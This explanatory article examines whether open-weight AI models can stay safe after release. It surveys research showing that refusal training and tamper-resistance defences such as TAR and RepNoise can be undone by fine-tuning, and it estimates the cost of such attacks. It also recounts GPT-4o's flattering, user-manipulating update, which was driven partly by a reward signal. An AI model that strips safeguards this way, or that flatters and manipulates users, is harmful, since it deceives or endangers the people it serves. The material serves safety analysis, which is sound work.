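# Can open-weight AI models backed by large companies be kept safe after release?

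## What does a company give up when it publishes a model's weights?

An open-weight AI model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and alter. Meta, Google, OpenAI, Nvidia, Mistral and Moonshot AI all publish such models, and large companies also provide money, hosting or computing power to open projects they do not run. Most of the strongest systems remain closed, which means they run only on servers that the developer controls or authorises, and customers reach them through an app or a programming interface (API). In July 2026 more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, urged American policymakers in an open letter not to prohibit open weights. The signatories conceded that such models carry "real and distinct risks", according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. Many of those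 risks arise because a company that can switch off its own service cannot switch off a copy on somebody else's computer.

### What the file contains

Weights are the numbers a model learns in training. A language model receives text as a string of tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes it through layers of arithmetic that use the weights as multipliers. The result is a probability for every token that could come next. The model adds one token to the text and repeats the process. The code that does this arithmetic is fairly generic, so differences in what models can do, such as how good they are at chemistry, come almost entirely from the weights.

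A model's weights are expensive to produce but cost almost nothing to copy. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the larger gpt-oss model has 116.8 billion parameters and took 2.1 million hours to train on Nvidia H100 chips, equivalent to about 240 years on a single chip. The trained model fits in a 60.8-gibibyte file and runs on one graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. The smaller model runs on machines with 16 gigabytes, as many laptops have.

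Developers build a model like this in two broad stages. In pretraining, they have it predict the next token across a huge body of text, trillions of tokens for gpt-oss, and adjust the weights slightly whenever the prediction is off. The result is a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data that people can adapt to many uses. It has learned a great deal but has no settled habit of answering questions or declining them. It gets those habits from fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company does this. OpenAI first trains the model on ideal responses written by people or existing models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, OpenAI scores them against a set of reward signals, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

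Refusal training uses the same process to teach a model to decline harmful requests. For gpt-oss, OpenAI also filtered hazardous biosecurity material out of the pretraining data. Both are safeguards, meaning measures intended to stop a model from giving dangerous help, and both work through the weights, so they are included in the file the company publishes. But refusal training changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge of grammar and chemistry, and anyone who has the file can train the model further and reverse those changes.

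### Open weights and open source

Companies often call these releases "open source", which is usually wrong. The Open Source Initiative, the body that approves open-source software licences, published a definition of open-source AI in 2024. It requires developers to let anyone use the system for any purpose, study it, modify it and share it. To make modification practical, developers must also release the parameters, the complete code for training and running the system, and "data information". This is a description of all the training data, including data the developer cannot share, detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. It must cover where the data came from and how the developer selected, labelled and filtered it.

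An open-weight release needs to include only the model's parameters. In the Open Source Initiative's comparison of open-weight and open-source AI, the developer of an open-weight model keeps the training code and dataset. This limits safety review, because an outsider with only the weights can test how the model behaves but cannot check what hazardous material it was trained on or find when in training a fault arose.

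Some critics think the definition is too lenient. Schneier (2024), in *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of "Open Source AI"*, objected that training data is the source code of a neural network, since developers use it to program the model, and that a definition which lets developers withhold any of it "makes no sense". The Open Source Initiative answers in *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* that practitioners do not necessarily need the original data to modify a trained model. The Initiative also wants open-source AI to exist in fields where the law forbids sharing data. Its argument is stronger than Schneier's for people adapting a model, because fine-tuning starts from the weights, but weaker for people auditing what a model has learned.

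Few well-known models meet even the lenient standard. Slides from the OSPO Alliance (2025), a network of open-source programme offices, list Pythia and OLMo as examples of open-source AI, and Meta's Llama and Mistral's Mixtral as models that do not comply. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) compared sixteen notable open releases and found none that came with the data recipe the Initiative requires.

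### From closed service to full openness

A company has more than two ways to release a model. At the closed end, it can sell access only to some customers. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as its general product, Claude Fable 5.2, with fewer cybersecurity and biology safeguards. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) describes Mythos as available only to organisations that pass Anthropic's verification programmes and to some enterprise customers. A company can also let customers fine-tune a closed model on its own servers without handing over the weights. Safeguards can still fail under this arrangement. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that several of the studies showing how fine-tuning defeats safeguards used this kind of fine-tuning service.

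In a staged release, a company gives access to successively larger groups before it publishes the weights, or instead of publishing them. The French company Mistral opened its one-trillion-parameter Large 4 as an API preview on 6 October 2026 and planned to publish the weights on 27 October (Stanciuc, 2026, *Europe's Mistral launches Large 4 to challenge China's lead*). It published them on 29 October, after three weeks of extra training (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*). Moonshot AI, a Chinese start-up, unveiled Kimi K3 on 17 July and promised the weights by 27 July (Krywko, 2026, *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*). These gaps give a developer a little time to see unexpected uses and change its plans, though ten days is not long enough to learn much.

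Companies release weights under different licences. OpenAI released gpt-oss under Apache 2.0, a standard permissive software licence, alongside a usage policy, while Meta attached commercial conditions to its latest release. The most open projects publish their data and training code as well as the weights, and Mozilla praises a Swiss public consortium for releasing all three.

By early December 2026, the main publishers of open-weight models included most of the large American AI companies. Meta released Muse Spark Open on 15 October. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), it has 816 billion parameters and can run on two Apple desktop computers. It is much larger than Muse Glimmer, which Meta released in August, as noted in CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks*. Google publishes the Gemma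 family, now in its fourth generation, and OpenAI publishes gpt-oss and two safety models built on it. Nvidia plans to expand its Nemotron line, and Amazon has released its first open-weight model, according to UA.News' *Amazon unveils open-weight AI model, Nvidia to expand model lineup*. Among Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba all publish weights, and Moonshot has followed Kimi K3 with K3.1 Pro, the largest open model in the world according to People's Daily Online's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026). K3.1 Pro also led the open-weight models in a ranking by the engineer Sebastian Raschka on 3 December, as reported in HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*. Several of these companies keep their best models closed, including the flagships that OpenAI, Google and Alibaba launched in November.

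### Controls that end with release

A company that runs its own model adds several safeguards outside the weights, and releasing the weights removes them. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told CBS News that safeguards on an open-weight model are "effectively meaningless". He is right about the safeguards outside the weights, but the claim is too strong for those inside them, since an unaltered copy of gpt-oss still follows OpenAI's safety policies by default.

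**Filters.** Many developers run separate programs that check each request before it reaches the model and each answer before it reaches the user, and block what looks dangerous. A developer can publish such a filter with the weights. Casper and colleagues consider this valuable but add that anyone running the model can easily disable the filter. Whoever runs the copy therefore decides whether to use it. OpenAI warned that developers and businesses using gpt-oss would in some settings have to add their own safeguards to match the protections on its hosted models.

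A company that publishes a model's weights gives up the ability to check who uses the model. A closed developer can ask who its customers are and offer riskier abilities only to those it has verified, as Anthropic does with Mythos 5.2. Many people will use an open-weight model through a hosting company, which may run its own checks, but a determined user can avoid them by downloading the weights. The developer can still enforce its licence, but only if it finds out that someone has broken it.

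When people run a model on private hardware, its developer can't see their requests or close their accounts. Anthropic discovered people using Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, banned and reported the accounts, and used what it had learned to strengthen its safeguards. It could do this because the requests passed through its own systems. A hosting platform such as Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, can count how many times a model is downloaded, but this measures only demand, not what people do with the model.

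A company that publishes a model's weights can no longer make every user adopt a fix. If the model runs only on its own servers, the company can replace a faulty version, and every user gets the new one at the next request. After release, it can still publish a corrected version, and careful operators will install it, but no one has to. People who like the old version because of its fault have good reason to keep it.

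A company can also withdraw a closed model, and a government can force it to. In 2026 the US Department of Commerce restricted access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 through an export-control directive, which it lifted on 30 June, according to Shivam's *Open AI models gain industry support, but security commitments diverge*. Such an order works because one operator controls access to the model. A developer can make an open-weight model harder to get by deleting it from the platforms that host it, but Casper and colleagues know of no reliable way to stop people from using and sharing the copies they already have. Shivam considers this permanence an advantage for users, who can keep running a model after its developer drops it or changes the commercial terms.

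### A model OpenAI took back and one it could not

In April 2025 OpenAI had to quickly undo an update to GPT-4o, a closed model in ChatGPT. The rollout had begun on 24 April and finished the next day. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive acts. OpenAI partly blamed a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it said may have weakened the signal that had limited flattery.

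OpenAI's automated evaluations of the update looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no evaluation that tracked flattery and launched the update anyway. Two days of live use exposed the fault. Late on Sunday the company changed the system prompt, the instructions that a model receives before every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

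Casper and colleagues compare this with gpt-oss, whose weights OpenAI published on 5 August 2025. When they wrote, people were downloading the larger model from Hugging Face more than three million times a month, and OpenAI could not have reversed the release. The company knew this beforehand. It wrote in the model card that attackers could fine-tune the models to get past refusals, and that it would then be unable to add mitigations or "to revoke access".

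The comparison shows what OpenAI could do about a flaw, and isn't evidence that gpt-oss had a similar one. It also makes the closed model look slightly better than it should, because an accidental flaw is easier to deal with in either kind of model. If gpt-oss had turned out to flatter its users, OpenAI could have posted a better version, most operators would probably have switched, and the harm would have shrunk. A release that can't be undone does the most damage when the flaw is useful to somebody, because the people who most need to lose access are then the least likely to give it up. This could happen if a model proved better at helping with a weapon than its developer believed.

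A company that publishes weights also has to find serious problems in testing, before release. OpenAI learned from GPT-4o that its evaluations would not catch everything and that real-world use helps it spot problems. Relying on real-world use is workable for a closed model, because the company can act on what it learns.

### Three meanings of "kept safe"

Some people who ask whether an open-weight model can be kept safe mean whether it will still refuse harmful requests. When Mistral published Large 4, it reported that the model declined an average of 96.6% of malicious cyber requests across three public test sets, the highest rate the company had measured among open models. DeepSeek-V4-Pro declined about half. These are Mistral's own figures, and they apply to the model as released. Mistral also reported that Large 4 scores 51% on an index of how well models find, reproduce and patch software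 vulnerabilities. The published weights therefore contain much of the skill an attacker would want, and the model's training to refuse limits access to it.

Others mean that the model lacks the dangerous ability, so removing its refusals gains an attacker little. OpenAI made this sort of claim about gpt-oss. It fine-tuned the larger model for biological and cyber misuse, and its internal safety group concluded that even then the model did not reach the level that OpenAI calls "High" capability. This kind of safety is more robust than a refusal rate because it accounts for tampering, meaning changes to the weights that defeat safeguards or add harmful abilities. But it holds only to the extent that OpenAI's testers did what a capable attacker would do.

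The phrase can also mean that some people will misuse the model but other defences will keep the harm to society tolerable. The companies behind the July letter relied on this idea when they argued that open models help defenders find and repair vulnerabilities. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, disagreed that open weights make safeguards easier to develop and thought the opposite was at least as likely. A developer can't settle that dispute by testing its own model, because the answer depends on how fast other people patch their software and on what attackers could already do without the release.

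## Do safeguards survive once anyone can change the weights?

Safeguards mostly do not survive. Refusal training changes a model's responses more than its underlying knowledge, so someone who has the weights can reverse the training and keep nearly all of the model's ability. Researchers have proposed dozens of safeguards that should be harder to remove, but most have failed when other teams tested them.

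### Why refusals come off easily

A model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining. Refusal training comes later, uses far less material, and can teach the model to decline harmful requests without removing the chemistry or biology knowledge it would use to answer them.

*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) checked this by measuring knowledge and willingness separately. It measured knowledge with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The questions are harmless in themselves, but answering them takes expertise that weapons work also requires. The researchers scored each model by which of the four answer letters it gave the highest probability, not by what it wrote, so a written refusal could not lower its score. Meta's Llama 3 models scored about the same with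 their safeguards removed as with them intact.

Removing the safeguards takes little computing power. Casper and colleagues think it may take minutes and cost tens of dollars, even for a model that resists thousands of steps of fine-tuning. Removal sometimes makes the model's answers worse. When Dombrowski and colleagues used fine-tuning to remove the safeguards from the Llama models, the models' answers to harmless trivia questions typically scored 10 to 30 percentage points lower than before, as rated by a judge model, though the loss shrank as the models got larger. Another method, which involves no training, left the quality almost unchanged.

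Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's refusals by accident. Suppose a company fine-tunes an open model to answer questions about its products. The training adjusts the weights to fit the new examples, and if none of them includes a refusal, nothing in the training preserves the model's tendency to refuse. *TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Tseng and colleagues, 2026) found that fine-tuning on harmless data made models more likely to answer harmful requests, with little loss of ability. The company may not notice the change. If it then publishes its version or offers it as a service, people with bad intentions can use it.

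### Measuring the safety gap

Dombrowski and colleagues use the term "safety gap" for the difference between how dangerous a model is with its safeguards and how dangerous it is without them. To calculate it they first estimate the model's effective dangerous capability:

effective dangerous capability = accuracy on hazardous subjects × rate of compliance with dangerous requests

The safety gap is this figure for the stripped model minus the figure for the original. The researchers measured accuracy on WMDP and compliance on a separate set of about 1,100 open-ended requests for help with biological, chemical and cyber attacks, which they generated with a language model.

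Suppose a model answers 70% of the hazardous questions correctly and complies with 5% of dangerous requests. Its effective dangerous capability is 0.70 × 0.05, or 3.5%. If someone strips the safeguards and compliance rises to 95%, the figure becomes 66.5%, a gap of 63 percentage points. A weaker model with 40% accuracy looks about equally safe with its safeguards on, at 2%, but the same change in compliance raises its figure only to 38%, a gap of 36 points.

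The real results for Llama 3 follow the same pattern. Dombrowski and colleagues tested five sizes, from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. Accuracy on the biology questions rose with size from about 55% to about 85%. The original models typically complied with fewer than 5% of dangerous biology requests, and the stripped ones with up to 95%. Effective dangerous capability therefore stayed below 5% for most of the originals but grew with size once the safeguards were removed. The original 70-billion-parameter model was an exception, because it complied more readily than the other originals. At 95% compliance, effective dangerous capability would be about 52% for the smallest stripped model and about 81% for the largest. These are upper limits, because not every stripped model complied that often. The gap between original and stripped models also widened with size for Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models,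 which ranged from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters.

A refusal rate is a poor guide to the danger of an open release. Larger models know more but also refuse more consistently, so test results for the intact model stay flat while a copy stripped of its safeguards gets more dangerous. Few developers have published tests of anything but the intact model. When Casper and colleagues wrote, gpt-oss was the only leading open-weight model they knew of whose developer had reported results for a deliberately misused copy before release.

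The measure is rough. It assumes that a model that does well on multiple-choice questions would also answer dangerous requests correctly. If it would not, the figure is too high. Random guessing also scores 25% on four-option questions, so a model with no relevant knowledge would still show a gap of 22.5 points if its compliance went from 5% to 95%. How the gap grows with model size is therefore more informative than its level in any one model. Dombrowski and colleagues add that two model families are too few to show that the pattern is general.

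### Safeguards designed to resist tampering

Unlearning is an attempt to remove knowledge that a model has already learned. Developers train the finished model to do badly on a collection of hazardous text, called the forget set, while preserving its performance on ordinary text, called the retain set. In data filtering, by contrast, developers leave the hazardous text out of the training data from the start.

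Other methods disrupt the model's internal representations, the intermediate numbers that each layer passes to the next. One of them, Representation Noising (RepNoise), trains a model so that harmful questions and answers produce something close to random noise in every layer, which is meant to leave the model nothing useful to build an answer from. Circuit breaking instead pushes the representations of harmful requests away from the ones the model would normally form. Researchers often use techniques like these for unlearning, so the categories overlap.

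Developers can also simulate tampering during training. They repeatedly attack the model, and after each attack they adjust the weights so that the same attack would have achieved less. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) developed one such method, Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. It became one of the main test cases for this approach.

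### How TAR works

Tamirisa and colleagues started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an eight-billion-parameter model, and applied an ordinary unlearning safeguard that pushed the model's internal representations of hazardous text towards random values. This safeguard only had to make the model do badly on hazardous questions before any attack, and did not need to resist tampering.

The researchers then ran 750 rounds of tamper-resistance training. In each round, the training program simulated attackers fine-tuning the current model for 64 steps, each of which adjusts the weights once after the model processes a batch of examples. The program measured how much hazardous ability each attack recovered and calculated which changes to the weights from before the attack would have reduced that recovery. It also ran the model on ordinary text and calculated which changes would keep its predictions good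 and its internal representations close to what they had been. It then applied a weighted mixture of the two sets of changes.

In symbols, with θ standing for the model's weights, the training looks for the θ that gives the lowest value of

λ₁ × L₁(attack(θ)) + λ₂ × L₂(θ)

L₁ penalizes the model's hazardous ability after an attack, averaged over the simulated attackers. L₂ penalizes the loss of ordinary ability. The λs weight the two penalties, and for biosecurity the researchers set λ₁ to 4 and λ₂ to 1.

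It may not be feasible to calculate exactly how each original weight affects a model after 64 further training steps, so TAR treats the attacker's changes as a fixed amount added to the weights.

Tamirisa and colleagues also had to choose a training target for the defence. Earlier work had trained the defence to maximise the attacker's training error. When they tried this, the model learned to make the error rise sharply in the first few steps, after which the attacker quickly recovered. They had more success training the model so that, when attacked, it would spread its probabilities evenly over the possible next tokens in hazardous text. With this target, the defence eventually lasted through all 64 simulated steps.

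They then attacked the finished models with up to 26 variants of fine-tuning, most of them 500 steps long. The table shows accuracy on the WMDP questions, where guessing would score 25%, and the loss in general knowledge that came with the defence.

| Subject | Original model | TAR before attack | TAR after attack (average) | Loss of general knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 12.6 points |
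| Chemical security | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 11.7 points |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 7.5 points |

After the same attacks, models with the other defences in the comparison recovered to between 61% and 66% on biosecurity, so TAR looked like a large advance. But it also lowered general knowledge by 10 points, and few developers would publish a model with that large a loss. TAR did much less for refusals. After tampering, prompts designed to get harmful answers worked 72.5% of the time on the ordinary refusal-trained model and 63.9% on the TAR version.

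### What other testers found

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) retested TAR and RepNoise in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, using the models, code and attack settings that each defence's developers had published. The original code presented the training examples in a fixed order, so an attack gave the same result every time. Qi and colleagues shuffled the examples and ran each attack five times.

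Tamirisa and colleagues reported that two of three attacks on the biosecurity version of TAR failed completely and that the third recovered only part of the model's knowledge. When other researchers ran each attack five times, the best run of each brought accuracy above 60%, close to where the model had been before the defence. Some of the attacks on RepNoise also succeeded fully in their best run. Because an attacker can keep trying until a run works, a defence that stops most runs will soon fail.

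Small changes to the attacks made them succeed more reliably. Qi and colleagues suspect that TAR worked largely by making the start of an attacker's training unstable, causing weight changes so big that they damaged the model. An attacker who trains more carefully can avoid this. This is a problem for TAR because Tamirisa and colleagues chose their training target partly to avoid defences that only disrupt the first few steps.

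The hazardous knowledge also seemed to remain in the weights. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the TAR model on its own retain set, which contains none of the material the model was supposed to forget, its biosecurity score largely recovered. Fine-tuning the RepNoise model on 100 harmless examples restored much of its ability to answer harmful questions. Training cannot teach a model facts that are not in the training text, so the safeguards must have suppressed the knowledge without erasing it.

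The testers got around the safeguard in an earlier version of the TAR model without changing its weights. When they put the multiple-choice questions into Llama's normal chat format and read the full replies, accuracy rose from about 25% to over 45%. A later version fixed this fault but became oversensitive to harmless biology questions.

The two teams disagree partly over how to score the defence across many attacks. The version of the TAR paper that Qi and colleagues examined claimed resistance to as many as 5,000 steps of fine-tuning and gave its main results as an average over 28 attacks. Twenty of these were variations on fine-tuning with a single dataset. Two used a form of fine-tuning that needs fewer computing resources, and these got past the defence but barely affected the average. Because attackers choose an attack that works rather than one at random, security depends on the worst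 result. The current version of the TAR paper, by Tamirisa and colleagues, claims resistance to hundreds of steps and acknowledges that robustness varies with the type of fine-tuning.

Casper and colleagues found the same thing across the wider literature. Developers of defences often report that their models withstand thousands or tens of thousands of hostile training examples, but when others test them, the best methods last only several hundred training steps. The gap is a little smaller than it sounds, because a single step can cover dozens of examples. TAR's developers, however, claimed that it withstood 5,000 steps, and Qi and colleagues broke it with attacks of 1,000 steps.

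### Testing 21 models in the same way

Each team that proposed a defence had tested it with its own attacks and measure of success, which made it hard to compare defences. Hossain and colleagues built TamperBench to run the same tests on every model. They used it on 21 models of up to 8 billion parameters from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. Five were copies of Llama-3-8B-Instruct to which other researchers had added defences, including TAR.

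The nine types of attack cover both deliberate and accidental damage to safeguards. Six fine-tune the model on harmful material in various forms, two fine-tune it on harmless material, and one interferes with its internal representations while it runs. For each combination of model and attack, Hossain and colleagues tried 40 settings and kept the one that produced the most harmful model, provided its score on a test of general ability had not fallen by more than a tenth. They needed that limit because a crude attack can remove a model's refusals but also damage its abilities so badly that it is unlikely to be much help with anything. In one attack without the limit, Qwen3-8B's score on the general test fell from 59% to 18%.

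A grading program scored each answer from 0 to 1 based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. Each of the 21 models scored above 0.74 under the attack that worked best against it, and the undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters scored between 0.86 and 0.90. In a few preliminary attacks that Hossain and colleagues ran on larger models, Qwen3-32B scored 0.88 and Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 0.93, which was similar to or higher than the scores of smaller models in the same families.

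Adding defences made little difference. TAR lowered Llama's worst score by 0.12, but the defended model got only 18% on the general test, against about 45% for the ordinary one. Most of that loss came from wrong answers, though some came from answers in the wrong format. Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences themselves to three models each, and none withstood all the attacks while leaving the model useful.

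The defences did better against a weaker attacker. In one experiment, the researchers limited the attacker to 64 steps and to training data that was only 2% harmful, and they tuned two of the defences specifically for these conditions. One of them, Booster, cut the score of an attacked Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. When the researchers removed the limits, the score was at least 0.82 with either defence on every model they tried.

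The University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* announces the same study, which Waterloo led with the AI security group FAR.AI, so it does not cover a second set of 21 models. Its description of them as 21 of the most popular open-weight models is generous, since almost a quarter are variants of one Llama model and all are small by the standards of late 2026. Even the 70-billion-parameter model is less than a tenth the size of Meta's Muse Spark Open. The preliminary results give no reason to think size protects a model, but the researchers did not tamper with any of the current leading models.

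TamperBench is also incomplete, because Hossain and colleagues looked only at defences that try to keep a model refusing harmful requests, not at models that lack the knowledge to answer them. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that researchers have concentrated too much on fine-tuning, when people who run a model themselves can manipulate its prompts or internal representations with fewer resources. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, the attack on internal representations had comparatively mild effects on models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, so this route may matter much more for some models than for others.

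### Is it enough to raise the cost?

People who work on these defences can reply that a safeguard does not have to be unbreakable. Casper and colleagues accept that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any safeguard, and say the realistic aim is to make that work onerous. Qi and colleagues criticise TAR and RepNoise but allow that both may make attacks harder in some cases. They compare a good safeguard to a burglar-resistant safe. A TL-15 safe must withstand an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes. Its buyer knows how much protection to expect, and 15 minutes is often long enough to make a burglar go elsewhere.

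The comparison with safes shows the value of making modest, testable claims, but it offers less reassurance about deterrence. Every burglar has to open the safe himself, whereas one person can remove an open-weight model's safeguards and publish the result for everyone else to download. According to Casper and colleagues, people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

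Suppose, using invented numbers, that a better defence raised the cost of removing a model's safeguards from $50 to $50,000. If a thousand people wanted the modified model and each had to do the work alone, nearly all would give up. But if one of them paid and shared the file, the other 999 could use it for free. The defence therefore has to stop the most capable person who is willing to share. That person may be a hobbyist who wants an unrestricted model and has no plan to hurt anyone.

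Making safeguards harder to remove still has some value. It can delay the first copy without them, although a defence that lasts several hundred training steps delays it very little. It also helps people who don't intend to remove the safeguards. In TamperBench, a defence called CRL lowered Llama's average score after harmless fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26, but did almost nothing against deliberate attacks. This is a modest benefit for a company whose customers will adapt its model to ordinary business uses.

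Tamirisa and colleagues assumed that no attacker would spend a significant fraction of what it took to pretrain the model, because someone willing to spend that much could train a model without safeguards. This suggests that a defence would have to make attacks that expensive to stop a determined attacker, and that making them more expensive still wouldn't help. Current safeguards are nowhere near that level. The larger gpt-oss model took millions of chip-hours to train, while an attack may cost tens of dollars.

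An attacker might need training data as well as computing power. If a model really lacked some piece of hazardous knowledge, the attacker would have to find accurate material on the subject and train the model on it, and someone able to do that may need the model's help less. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether needing such data would deter attackers much. It could do so only if the knowledge was actually missing, and in the models that Qi and colleagues tested, harmless text was enough to bring it back.

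## Can dangerous knowledge be left out of a model before release?

Developers can leave out much of the dangerous knowledge, at least in biology, by filtering the training data. Unlike refusal training and unlearning, filtering can leave no hidden knowledge for an attacker to recover. But the best public evidence comes from small models, and a filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone puts in the prompt.

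O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this kind of data filtering in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). The team came from EleutherAI (a non-profit research group), the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. They trained one model on all their data and others on filtered versions of it, then tried to teach those models the removed material.

### How the filter worked

A modern training set contains hundreds of millions of documents, too many for people to read, so the researchers began with a keyword search, which takes little computing power. They took 24,453 documents on hazardous biology that the WMDP benchmark team had collected for unlearning research, and had a language model list the key terms in them. A program then searched every training document for those terms. Documents containing fewer than two of the terms stayed in the training set without further checks, and more than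 90% passed this way.

The word search also catches harmless text, such as advice to cover your cough that happens to mention pathogens. The researchers therefore added a second stage, in which a small language model estimates how likely a document is to contain hazardous material. They trained this classifier on about 198,000 labelled documents, and it discards any document that scores above a set threshold. Running it took about 0.83% of the computing needed to train the main model. The whole filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 Nvidia H100 chips.

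Each main model had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens, the last 50 billion of them in a final phase with more high-quality and specialised text. For the "strong filter" model, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed every document the word search caught, which was 8.42% of the documents in the main phase and 9.36% in the final one. The "weak filter" model had the same main phase, but in the final phase they used the classifier to keep some of the caught documents and removed only 4.96%. The researchers chose to remove too much text rather than too little, and the word list was the only filter for most of both models' training.

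### What the filtered models knew

O'Brien and colleagues measured hazardous knowledge with the biology questions from WMDP, but first they had to fix the test, because always picking the longest of the four answers gets 46% of the original questions right. They made one version without the questions that other language models could answer from the options alone. In another version, they never show the model the options together. Instead, they measure the probability the model assigns to each answer separately and count the most probable one as its choice.

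The filtered models scored about as well as guessing on the version without visible options. On the multiple-choice version, they did better than guessing but clearly worse than the unfiltered model. The researchers saw no overall loss on tests of common sense, reading and general knowledge outside biology.

They compared filtering with circuit breaking, and with a version of circuit breaking that adds simulated attacks on the model's internal representations during training. Before any tampering, the approaches performed about equally well, with circuit breaking slightly better on the multiple-choice questions and filtering slightly better on the others. The researchers left out TAR because it takes a lot of computation to run and had done badly in other teams' tests.

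The differences appeared when the researchers fine-tuned each model on the 24,453 hazardous documents. They went through the set twice, for a total of 305 million tokens and about 10,000 steps. The filtered models learned some of the material but still scored well below the unfiltered model. The researchers estimate that filtering withstood more than ten times as much hostile fine-tuning as the defences added after training.

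They also fine-tuned the models on Wikipedia articles. This quickly undid circuit breaking, much as harmless text had restored the hazardous knowledge in the TAR model that Qi and colleagues tested. The filtered models' hazard scores did not change, which is the study's best evidence that the knowledge was missing rather than hidden.

One attack, which interfered with the filtered models' internal representations, was surprisingly effective. It raised scores on the multiple-choice questions, but not on the version that didn't show the answer options. The researchers suspect that it worked through general tricks for answering multiple-choice questions.

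Besides filtering out hazardous documents, the team tried teaching the models falsehoods. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the documents to include errors, then mixed the rewritten versions into the final phase of training. This worked no better than filtering alone, and it often raised the models' scores on the hazardous questions. Even with errors, the documents may have made the models familiar enough with the biology to guess better.

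A company would find the job harder than the experiment suggests. The researchers drew their word list from documents collected for the same benchmark that supplied the test questions, so they knew quite precisely what to remove. A developer worried about real weapons has no such documents and must decide for itself which parts of virology are too dangerous to teach, a problem O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge they did not address. But the attack also used the benchmark's documents, so the attacker had the same advantage as the defender.

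### The price of putting the knowledge back

The computing cost of such an attack is easy to estimate. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, two to run the model and four to work out how to adjust the weights. For the attack on a filtered model, that gives

6 × 6.9 billion parameters × 305 million tokens ≈ 1.26 × 10¹⁹ operations

If a rented chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second and costs $3 an hour, the attack would take 8.8 hours and cost about $26. In practice, O'Brien and colleagues needed about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, which is 34 chip-hours, or about $100 at the same price.

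Casper and colleagues' remark that tampering may cost tens of dollars is therefore about right for a model of this size, although the attack took hours, not the minutes they also mention. It used less than a thousandth of the computing that went into training the model. It also fell short of full recovery, so a complete attack would cost more. O'Brien and colleagues give little weight to the 10,000 steps, because anyone who can run 100 steps can almost certainly run thousands more for very little money.

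The cost grows in proportion to the size of the model. For one with 816 billion parameters, as many as Meta's Muse Spark Open has, the same calculation gives about $3,100, or $12,000 at the slower speed the researchers achieved. Both figures are rough. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, which makes training cheaper, but splitting a model across many chips wastes time and takes skill. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that fine-tuning the largest open models takes so much computing power and expertise that the risk lies mainly with well-resourced actors. Their framework is a joint project of the safety organisation Concordia AI and Z.AI, which publishes such models. The expertise required may well stop most people, but a bill of a few thousand dollars would not.

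Finding text to train on is a larger obstacle. Each repeat of the same documents teaches the model less, so longer training requires more text. O'Brien and colleagues note that the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and they guess that good material for an attack could cost tens of thousands of dollars and take a lot of expert time. The $200,000 also paid for thousands of test questions that an attacker does not need, and some of the documents are just biology papers. But WMDP was designed to be fairly harmless, and material that would teach a model to help with an actual weapon should be harder to find. A novice would also struggle to tell good instructions from bad ones.

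OpenAI's staff tried to make gpt-oss as dangerous as they could, and reported in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) that assembling some of their biology data probably took more expertise than a novice has. The need for expertise protects against novices only until an expert assembles such data and shares it. Nobody has established how much effort a truly hazardous dataset would take to assemble, or how well a model would learn from it.

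### Why filtering did little for gpt-oss

Anthropic also published a filtering experiment in August 2025. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* reports that filtering reduced harmful capabilities while preserving useful ones. This supports the claim that filtering keeps knowledge out of a model, but a lower score before fine-tuning does not show how far fine-tuning could restore the harmful capabilities.

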